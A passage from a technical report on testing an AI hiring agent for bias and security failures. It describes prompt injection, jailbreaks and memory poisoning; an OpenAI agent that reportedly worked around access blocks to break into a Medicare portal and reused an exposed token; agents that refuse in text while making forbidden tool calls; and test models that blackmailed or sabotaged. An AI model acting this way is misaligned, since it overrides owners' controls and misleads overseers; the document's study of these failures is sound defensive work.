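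The review by Moia and colleagues covers 198 works, classifies each threat under confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates its severity. With only these three labels, misuse has to go under integrity, on the reasoning that the attacker has changed how the system behaves. That is reasonable for an attack that alters the rankings. An unprovoked insult fits none of the labels, because the review deliberately excludes safety and ethics to concentrate on attacks.

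None of the three schemes is organised by who can change the cause. Moia and colleagues come closest, because they match each defence to the development phase in which a team would apply it. Who can change the cause is probably the most useful of the four answers for a firm that bought its model, because the firm needs to know whom to contact.

### Bias that somebody planted

An attacker can plant bias in several places, and running the model alone helps to tell them apart. If someone added skewed examples to the training data, the bias is in the model's parameters and persists when the model runs alone. If the bias came from a note in the agent's memory, as in the earlier example of the college whose certificates the agent learns to distrust, it disappears once the team empties the memory. This test shows where a bias is but not who put it there. A firm that finds a bias in the parameters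 usually cannot tell whether someone planted it and has to ask the provider.

The experiment can also miss planted bias. Xu and colleagues describe AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. For the screening firm, 0.1% of a year's applications would be 24 CVs. The figure may not apply to the firm's agent, but after such an attack, a comparison of average rankings could look normal while the agent treated a few applicants very differently.

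It may be hard to tell whether an adversary is behind a tool description. An agent chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive ones. Suppose the firm connects two services that verify qualifications, and the agent nearly always picks the one advertised as the most trusted. If that service has poor records for foreign universities, applicants with foreign degrees will rank lower. An attacker or a marketing department may have written the description, but the model's susceptibility to persuasive text and the harm to applicants are the same either way. The developer can remove the cause by specifying which service the agent uses, without first finding out what the writer intended.

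Lin, Sun and Shroff point out that attackers can exploit a model's predictable biases, so a bias that began without an adversary can attract one later. If word spread that the screening agent favoured a certain style of CV or a certain kind of employer, dishonest applicants would write their CVs to match. The team would then have to change its answer about the adversary, even though the agent had not changed.

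### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model and causes damage through the agent's permissions. Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to the model receiving instructions and CVs in a single stream of text. They also report the view that the weakness may be permanent and that designers should build systems to withstand it. The permissions create what security specialists call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

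Removing either the model's weakness or the agent's excess access would have prevented the leak, so neither is the single root cause and both belong on the register. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* divides the case in much the same way, treating prompt injection as a security problem and an overly trusting model as a safety flaw that makes the attack easier.

Moia and colleagues note that the literature often uses "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user who writes it wants that result, whereas a firm whose agent obeys a planted instruction is a victim of the injection. Jailbreaks also need no tools or outside data, so they still work when the model runs alone. A team that checked only whether the failure persists in the model alone would call a jailbreak a model failure, and one that checked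 only for an adversary would call it an attack.

People also disagree about whether jailbreaks matter much. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), by Qi, Huang and colleagues, draws a distinction that may explain why. Safety is concerned with the bad consequences of an AI failure, while security is concerned with protecting particular components and functions. Someone focused on consequences may dismiss a jailbreak that produces instructions anybody can find in a library, while someone responsible for protecting the model's refusals will count it as a breach, because the next jailbreak may produce something worse. Both positions are reasonable, and people can hold either one while agreeing on the facts.

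It helps deployers to classify a jailbreak by what the user obtained through it. If a recruiter gets the screening agent to write an abusive email to an applicant, the output harms the applicant, and a filter on outgoing mail would help. If the recruiter gets the agent to show files that recruiters are not allowed to see, the jailbreak breaches confidentiality. The fault then lies largely with the developer, who relied on the model to refuse when the database should have checked the recruiter's access rights.

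### Invented facts that become actions

Models sometimes invent facts, with or without an attacker, and an agent can then use those facts in its next step. Suppose the screening agent summarises a CV and adds a two-year employment gap that isn't in the original. The ranking step uses the summary instead of the CV and gives the applicant a low score, the agent stores the gap as a note, and the email tool sends a rejection. Xu and colleagues describe how such small errors accumulate over a long task, because each later decision relies on slightly false information. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that the same thing happens between agents when one accepts another's invented facts as true.

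This failure can happen without an adversary, because the model will invent facts on its own. But it damages integrity in a way that the biased ranking did not, because the firm's records now contain a false statement about an applicant. The loss depends on which tool receives the invented fact. If the agent makes up an email address and sends an applicant's file to it, a stranger may receive the file, which would breach confidentiality even though nobody attacked the firm.

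The provider can make the model invent details less often. The developer can change how the agent handles invented details, for instance by having the ranking step read the original CV or by requiring the agent to cite the line that supports each statement. An entry that lists only "model hallucinates" would miss the agent's design, the cause closer to the firm's control.

### Unauthorised access without an attacker

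In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by the agency Services Australia.

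According to the email OpenAI later sent the agency, the model found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data. In the same report, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks on the site had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. OpenAI's agents breached at least four Australian government websites, including the portal, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

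OpenAI said the activity took place during an internal evaluation in which its models "took actions we did not intend" (quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Much of the technical account comes from OpenAI itself. In November, the Australian government published its own review's recommendations but not its findings.

Nobody had attacked OpenAI's agent or asked it to break in, so judged by intent, this was a safety failure. But Services Australia lost confidentiality and, because of the test file, a little integrity, just as it would have to a human intruder. Whether there was an adversary depends on which organisation is recording the incident. OpenAI would record a model that didn't stop when a website refused it, while Services Australia would record an intruder. Services Australia would also have to fix the vulnerability in its server, regardless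 of who had found it.

The incident also shows a limit of the checksum argument. A checksum is enough against noise because noise doesn't adapt to defences. The agent looked for another way through, even though nobody malicious was directing it, so defences against accidents would have been too weak. A firm should therefore restrict an agent's access as if a capable intruder might be using it, even when the firm trusts everybody who instructs the agent.

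It's harder to say whether the failure would persist in the model alone. The agent couldn't have reached the portal without a network connection, but testing the model on an offline imitation website could show whether it tends to work around refusals. The test would have to use the same model with the same safeguards, since the model in this incident had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells.

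OpenAI could have changed the causes through the model's training, its safeguards and its access to the internet, and Services Australia could have changed them through the server. Instructions may matter too. OpenAI describes another case, from a test of hacking ability run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. While looking for a way into a simulated network, the model GPT‑5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and it registered accounts with outside companies. The agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the open internet, which the institute identified as a possible contributing cause. The screening firm can easily tell its agent what to do when the database refuses a request, but it shouldn't rely on that alone, because the blocks on the Medicare portal didn't stop OpenAI's agent.

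The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under such a rule, a company could report an incident without first deciding which kind it was.

### Six failures of the screening agent, sorted

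The table applies the four questions to the three original failures and three of the borderline cases. In the last row, the database denies the agent access to a set of old personnel files, and the agent finds another way to read them because they would help it rank the candidates.

| Failure | Needs an adversary? | Persists in the model alone? | What people lose | Who can change the cause | Where to file it |
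|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranks for one ethnic group | No | Yes | Fair treatment | Provider; the firm can stop using the agent to rank | Model-level failure |
| Insulting rejection email | No | Yes, though rarely | Safe treatment | Provider; the developer can filter emails | Model-level failure |
| Hidden instruction in a CV releases other applicants' data | Yes | The tendency to obey does, the leak doesn't | Confidentiality | Provider for the tendency; developer and firm for the access | System-level threat, linked to an entry for the model |
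| Note planted through a CV lowers the ranks of one college's graduates | Yes | The tendency to obey does, the lower ranks don't | Integrity of the memory, then fair treatment | Provider for the tendency; developer for what may enter the memory | System-level threat, shared with the fairness analysis |
| Invented employment gap leads to a rejection | No | The invention does, the rejection doesn't | Integrity of the records, fair treatment | Provider for the inventions; developer for checks against the CV | Model-level failure, linked to an entry for the missing check |
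| Agent gets around a refusal and reads personnel files | No | Unknown until somebody tests it on an imitation database | Confidentiality | Provider for the tendency; developer and firm for permissions and instructions | Both, with separate owners |

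## Testing the deployed agent for inherited bias and harmful outputs

The firm has to test the agent with its ranking criteria, company description, applicant database and email tool in place, even though the lower ranks and the insulting email both came with the model. The provider may well have published scores for bias and harmful text, but it tested the model with its own questions and instructions, without the firm's additions. Testing for bias mostly means giving the agent pairs of applications that differ only in which group the applicant seems to belong to.

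### What a provider's scores leave open

Adding context to a prompt can reveal bias that simpler tests miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave commercial and open models real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little else in the prompt, four open models invited Black and White candidates at rates that differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and text from its careers page, one model's gap grew from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The commercial models' gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer,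 but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

A real screening agent's instructions will probably include a description of the company and a request to be selective, and no provider can test every combination. The experiment left out detailed job descriptions, which might also change the results.

The firm also can't rely on the agent's explanations to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's suggested race or gender. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

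Instructions unrelated to applicants can also affect an agent's performance. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents whose prompts assigned them one of 23 personas, based on gender, origin, religion or profession. Performance fell by up to 26.2% on tasks unrelated to the persona. A developer who tells the screening agent what kind of recruiter to be has therefore changed what the provider measured.

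### Whether safe chat means safe actions

Most safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests in writing, but an agent can refuse in writing and still carry out the request. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in 17,420 runs across six fields, including employment. Each model was given simulated tools and, in most runs, a request it should have refused. The study checked separately whether the final message refused and whether the model had tried to make a forbidden tool call. All six models sometimes did both, including 219 times when they had been instructed to verify that each action was authorised.

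The standing instructions strongly affected how often the models avoided forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 31% of runs under neutral instructions, 73% when the instructions stressed safety, and 16% when they encouraged it to use its tools. For the other models, the best and worst wordings differed by 21 to 45 percentage points. Since the developer and deployer write these instructions, a single score from the provider can't account for their effect.

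*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in five open models. The study used 2,304 prompts in matched sets, each presenting the same request as plain chat and in versions with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool instructions. Tools may not explain the whole difference, because the versions with tools also named the tools to use. An agent can look safe in a test because it does very little. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

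In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went through came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. If the firm logged only the agent's messages, it would record such a case as a success.

Other evidence suggests that chat tests have some value. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a chat test of jailbreak resistance with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the two tests' rankings of 19 models had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. This is compatible with the other results, because a model that refuses more than its rivals in chat may also do less harm than they do as an agent, while still acting on many requests that it refuses in words.

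But a good score on one agent test doesn't carry over to other kinds of failure. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ran on three agent-safety tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for avoiding harmful tasks, 0.89 out of 1, but scored only 0.32 for resisting instructions planted in its data. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.42 for avoiding harmful tasks and 0.94 for resisting planted instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that this is because refusing a user's harmful request and resisting an instruction hidden in a document draw on different abilities. The firm's recruiters will rarely ask for anything harmful, so the score for resisting planted instructions is more relevant to the hidden-text CV. Neither score is evidence about the lower ranks.

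### Choosing the decision, the groups and the pairs

The firm should first choose a specific decision to test, because an agent may give two groups the same average score and still shortlist them at different rates if the scores near the cut-off differ. In the example, the decision is whether the agent shortlists an applicant for a particular vacancy. The firm should also take the groups and the acceptable gap from its fairness analysis and fix them before it sees any results. If it compares many groups and decisions and reports only the largest gap, it will probably find one to report even if the agent is fair. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 36 comparisons of a perfectly fair agent would produce about two false alarms on average.

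Next the firm makes two versions of each CV, with the same education, employment history and skills but different details that suggest the applicant's demographic group. The simplest detail to change is the name. This method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers fictitious applications under different names and counted the replies. It lets the firm attribute a consistent difference in the agent's output to the details it changed, which it can't do by comparing real applicants, who differ in many other ways.

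Names are a convenient but imperfect signal of ethnicity because they can also suggest social class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *AgentFairBench* that the two are hard to separate. Affiliations are another option. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one of broadly similar standing, such as Georgetown. This produced a gap in some models, although a university also suggests prestige and region. It makes sense to test names and affiliations separately as well as together, so that the firm can see which one the agent reacts to.

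Removing names from real applications wouldn't make the test unnecessary. In an experiment with 620 matched CVs and nine open models, *Beyond the Name* (2026) held the listed languages constant and still recovered demographic information from the remaining prose at an overall rate of 0.757. A model may infer much the same thing from a sentence about volunteering at a community centre as from a surname.

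Every base CV has to appear in both versions, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) at first found a penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale for Black applicants when they reworded their instructions. But in this part of the test, the Black names had been attached to weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

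Borderline CVs reveal bias with fewer pairs, because an outstanding candidate gets onto the shortlist under either name and a hopeless one under neither. But a test made up only of borderline CVs would exaggerate the gap among ordinary applicants. To estimate the size of the problem, the firm should use roughly the mix of applications it receives.

Matched pairs show whether the agent treats equal applications unequally, but not whether a criterion applied to everyone, such as an unbroken work history, excludes more people from one group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, similarly notes that an assessment that predicts performance well on average may still screen out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job. To find these problems, the firm has to compare the outcomes of real applicants and examine the criteria.

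### Running the whole agent

The test should use the same model version, instructions, retrieval and tools as the live agent, with harmless substitutes where an action would reach the outside world. The firm gives the agent a copy of the database and an email tool that saves messages without sending them. The firm runs the two versions of a CV separately and clears the agent's memory in between, since a note about the first version could affect the result for the second. It also mixes the test CVs with ordinary ones.

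The mixing is partly a precaution against models recognising the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of the same application, under names suggesting four different races, and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time. When later asked to say in their own words what the request had been for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. These results don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, but they do mean that such a test measures nothing useful. When the applications varied in quality, the models identified a fairness test unprompted in only 2% of cases.

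The order of the applications can also distort the result. In the same rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect the researchers measured. The screening agent ranks people too, so the firm should shuffle the CVs and make sure each version appears equally often in each position.

For every run, the firm records what the agent did as well as what it wrote: the score, the shortlist decision, the database queries, the notes it stored and the email it tried to send. Two applicants with the same score may still be treated differently. One may receive a warmer email, or the agent may search harder for reasons to reject one of them. Morla and colleagues tested for this kind of search by giving models the option to request another piece of information before deciding. They found no difference between groups, but the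 requests returned nothing and no tool ran, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can search a database.

Tool choice is worth recording because models aren't neutral between tools. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable online services, such as weather or translation services, with 100 requests per group. Each request was run five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once. A fair model would choose each service 20% of the time, and the bias score was the share of choices that would have to move to other services to reach that. A model that chose one service 60% of the time and the others 10% each would score 0.4. The score was calculated once for the services and once for positions in the list, and the two were averaged. The results ran from about 0.25 to 0.38. Some models repeatedly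 chose the same service, and others mainly chose whatever came early in the list.

This bias is between companies, and the experiment involved no applicants. In the screening agent, it could also put some applicants at a disadvantage, as in the earlier example of a qualification service with poor records for foreign universities. The firm can check for this by looking at which service the agent called for each version of a CV, and by rerunning some pairs of CVs with the services listed in a different order.

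A test limited to the agent might still miss where applicants drop out. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined five years of decisions at a public employment agency, across seven stages that included automated processing, human analysts and employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but individual stages had substantial disparities. So the firm should count how many of each version survive the summary, the ranking and the recruiter's review, as well as how many reach the shortlist.

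### What 300 against 230 means

Suppose the firm runs 1,000 pairs, with names and affiliations suggesting one group in the first version and another in the second. The agent shortlists 300 of the first versions and 230 of the second. The pairs divide as follows.

| | Second version shortlisted | Second version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First version shortlisted | 190 | 110 |
| First version rejected | 40 | 660 |

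The simplest measure is the ratio of the two rates: 23% divided by 30% is 0.77. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), has a guideline that compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The firm's agent falls below that line. (The guideline's legal future is uncertain, since the EEOC moved in October 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).)

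The ratio is easy to explain to a manager, but it doesn't account for chance. With 10 applicants in each group, shortlisting three from one and two from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the EEOC guideline, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The selection rates of 10% and 8% used earlier to compare risks give a ratio of exactly 0.80, which isn't below the four-fifths threshold, even though that gap meant six fewer people were selected each month.

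McNemar's test deals with chance. It ignores the 850 pairs in which the agent made the same decision twice, because they don't favour either version, and uses only the 150 in which the decisions differed. Agents are somewhat random, so a fair agent would also produce some split decisions, but they should fall about equally on each side, 75 and 75. The firm got 110 and 40. The statistic is the square of the difference divided by the sum:

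(110 − 40)² / (110 + 40) = 4,900 / 150 ≈ 32.7

For a fair agent, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value as high as 32.7 would come up by chance about once in 100 million tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives 31.7, which leads to the same conclusion.

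A firm needs both measures because the ratio shows the size of a gap, while McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly explain it. If the firm had run only 100 pairs and got 30 against 23, with 11 split decisions one way and 4 the other, the ratio would still be 0.77, but McNemar's statistic would be about 3.3, too low to rule out chance. A very large test can instead give strong evidence of a small gap. Among the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 split decisions favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. The statistical evidence of a gap is overwhelming, but the gap was only 2.12 percentage points. At a shortlisting rate of 30%, it would give a ratio of about 0.93.

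It helps to report the size of the gap with its uncertainty. The firm's gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 to 9.4 if the 1,000 pairs were made from 1,000 different CVs. If the firm had made 20 pairs from each of 50 CVs, results from the same CV would tend to be similar, and the real uncertainty would be larger. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement and adjusted their intervals for that reason.

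A firm that compares several groups can also mistake random variation for bias, as Morla and colleagues did in an early draft. They found that the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on the same input, which looked like clear evidence of bias. But the spread of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, just as the tallest and shortest of six people usually differ more in height than two people do. This accounted for nearly all of the apparent bias. The remedy is to compare the spread between six groups with the spread between six repeat runs.

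Before the firm trusts a result that shows no bias, it should check that its test can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in some of their results. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The firm can do the same by changing a known share of the recorded decisions and checking whether its analysis finds the change.

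A ratio of 0.77 in such a test is reason enough to stop the agent from ranking people until someone finds the cause. It doesn't show that the firm has disadvantaged real applicants, because the CVs are invented.

### Which group the bias favours

Researchers disagree about whom biased models favour. Karvonen and Marks found that every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They suspected that diversity language on one company's careers page was the cause, but removing it left the gaps about the same size. The two hiring studies described earlier, *Monocultural Biases* and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, mostly found race and gender bias in the same direction.

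Gao and colleagues studied how the direction of bias changes over time. They gave 14 models pairs of candidates for real entry-level job advertisements and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White and male candidates. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in post-training. That is plausible, but only one of the models predates 2024, and the experiment didn't compare any model before and after post-training.

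*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several other audits that found disadvantages for minorities. In one, models wrote hiring emails that favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern depended on the prompt. In another, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favoured names that sounded White and female. Models have also made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

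Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models favour minorities when rating people one at a time but penalise them when ranking them side by side, as an earlier study of charitable aid had suggested. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not find this reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Applicants with Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after this correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

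This null result is strong evidence about the conditions the researchers tested, but those conditions were simple. The prompts were minimal, with none of the company details that brought out the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and there were only 12 base applications for each field. So the two papers may conflict less than their headline results suggest. Newer models may also really be fairer. Testing the newest models with the full company context could help decide between these explanations.

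Morla and colleagues' results fall somewhere in between. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models and found that White men scored lowest in each of four hiring tests, less than 3 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one of those tests, though, the model selected 50% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. A small difference in scores can produce a large gap in selection if many candidates are close to the cut-off. The test used only 24 CVs, and this was the only one of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions with a ratio below four-fifths.

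It is therefore unwise for the firm to assume beforehand which group its agent will harm. McNemar's test can detect a gap in either direction, and the firm should also treat a gap that favours a minority as a failure, because losing a place on account of a name harms an applicant from any group. It should also avoid averaging across job types, since gaps in opposite directions would cancel out. If the agent favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs, the average gap could be zero even though the agent is unfair to both.

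### Rare insults and repeated attacks

A ranking bias affects many decisions a little, so an average describes it reasonably well. Insulting emails are rare, and the firm needs to know how rare. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 rejection emails and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with them. If the true rate of insulting emails were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The firm can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At 2,000 applications a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean up to six insulting emails.

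To show that the rate is below one email a month, the firm would need to check about 6,000 emails and find no insults. In general, if *n* trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. This assumes that the reader catches every insult. If the reader missed one in five, the upper limit after 1,000 emails with no insults found would be nearly 0.4%.

It also assumes that the test applications resemble real ones. An agent that is polite to ordinary applicants may be less polite to someone who sends an angry cover letter or applies repeatedly. The firm should test such cases too, but in a separate batch. The ordinary batch shows how often the agent goes wrong, and the difficult batch shows what it writes when it does. Combining them would give a rate for a mix of applicants that the firm doesn't actually get.

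Attacks differ because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works on average once in 1,000 independent tries, an applicant who tries it once will almost certainly fail. Someone who submits it 1,000 times has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of failing every time, and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 95%.

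A thousand trials without a failure are therefore much less reassuring for attacks than for emails. The attack success rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker can use the agent's responses to improve the next attempt, and a firm that notices the first few can block the rest. The firm's trials also cover only the attacks that its testers thought of.

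A single successful injection can also do far more harm than a single insulting email. The firm can reasonably set a target rate for insults. It should still measure and try to reduce the success rate of attacks, but it should plan as if one will succeed and work out what the agent could then reach.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the firm tested, because the model's maker can unintentionally change the agent's bias by updating the model. Earlier models in the same family are a poor guide to how the next one will behave. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Of two Meta models released four months apart, the smaller had the largest gap in favour of Black candidates of all 14 models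 tested, and the larger had no clear gap.

The firm should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the firm changes the agent's instructions, tools, memory or data sources, because Karvonen and Marks saw large gaps appear when only the prompt changed. If the provider offers fixed versions of its model, the firm should use one so that the model can't change unnoticed between tests.

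Running the model is cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for all of their roughly 17,500 planned runs. Most of the work is in preparing good pairs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that building dozens of matched CVs for each type of job every time a model changes takes too long for the pace at which companies release software. The paper proposes having language models write the base CVs and then create variants that each change one characteristic. This would save a lot of work, but a person should check a sample, because a model asked to change only a candidate's ethnicity may also change the hobbies, tone or writing quality.

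Reusing the same pairs makes versions easier to compare, but the firm should add some new ones each time in case the developer has tuned the instructions to the old set. The measured gap also varies by chance. With 1,000 new pairs for each version and about as many split decisions as before, the gap would have to change by more than about 3.3 percentage points before the firm could be reasonably sure that the agent had changed. A drop from 7 points to 5 after an update could therefore be due to chance.

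## What can be corrected in the model

Suppose the screening agent shortlists one group at 0.77 times the rate of another, and the gap persists when the model runs alone. Whether the firm can repair the model depends mostly on whether it is closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on the provider's computers, and customers send it text and receive text back. The provider of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or alter its calculations. The table lists the possible interventions, roughly in the order in which a model is built.

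| Intervention | What it changes | Who can do it with a closed model | Who can do it with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | What the model learns in pretraining | Provider | Provider, since anyone else would have to start again |
| Training on human or AI judgements | Which answers the model tends to give | Provider | Provider, or a developer with a research team |
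| Training on written principles | How the model behaves in situations nobody listed | Provider | Provider, or a developer with a research team |
| Fine-tuning on one's own examples | How the model does a particular task | Customers, if the provider offers it | Anyone with the hardware |
| Editing activations | The model's calculations while it runs | Provider | Anyone who runs the model |

A firm that uses a closed model without a fine-tuning service can do none of this itself. It can switch to a different model, which is the main way most deployers can change anything at the model level.

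### Selecting the training data

A provider can filter text before pretraining, for instance by using software to score each document for abuse and dropping the worst. This should make insulting emails rarer, but it does much less to stop a model from ranking people lower because of their ethnic group. The model learns that preference from huge numbers of ordinary sentences about who does which job, not from any single document. A provider that deleted all those sentences would have little left to train on.

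Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a more selective method. It confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, to modules of the model that can be switched on or off. This suits subjects with fairly clear boundaries, which attitudes to an ethnic group probably lack because they involve names, places, schools and jobs.

Data selection can't do much about the CV with hidden text either, because an agent has to follow instructions in ordinary language to be useful. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) therefore describe such weaknesses as insecure features rather than patchable bugs.

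### Training on judgements

In one common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The provider trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. An AI can also make the comparisons, which is cheaper and lets the provider cover more situations.

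Training a model on judges' ratings works best for harms that a judge can see in a single answer, such as an insulting email. A judge who sees one ranking of job candidates at a time won't notice that the model ranks one group lower, and may even reward a skewed ranking because its explanation reads well. A provider could address this by showing the judge pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's group, and penalising the model when its decisions differ.

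A provider can train a model to resist prompt injection by planting instructions in documents and rewarding the model for ignoring them. This can make attacks succeed less often, but current models still give way to persistent attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, report on a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents through the material the agents read. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, none of which withstood every attack.

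A model also learns from judgements only about the kinds of situation the provider included. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents. Nearly all the training meant to make those models harmless had used chats without tools. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with models, but it didn't prepare them to act as agents. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions to the same requests, behaviour in agent tests improved slightly faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Such gaps may help explain why some models refuse a request in writing and carry it out anyway.

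Anthropic has since automated some of this work, according to the German trade-press article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*. Its system searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept those that worked. It improved scores for ten kinds of misbehaviour without making the models less capable. But each improvement was on the benchmark for that misbehaviour, so it is unclear how the models would act elsewhere.

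### Training on written principles

Some providers write a document describing how their model should behave and train the model on it as well as on examples. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. These providers hope that a model that has learned the reasons for a rule will apply them in situations the examples don't cover.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

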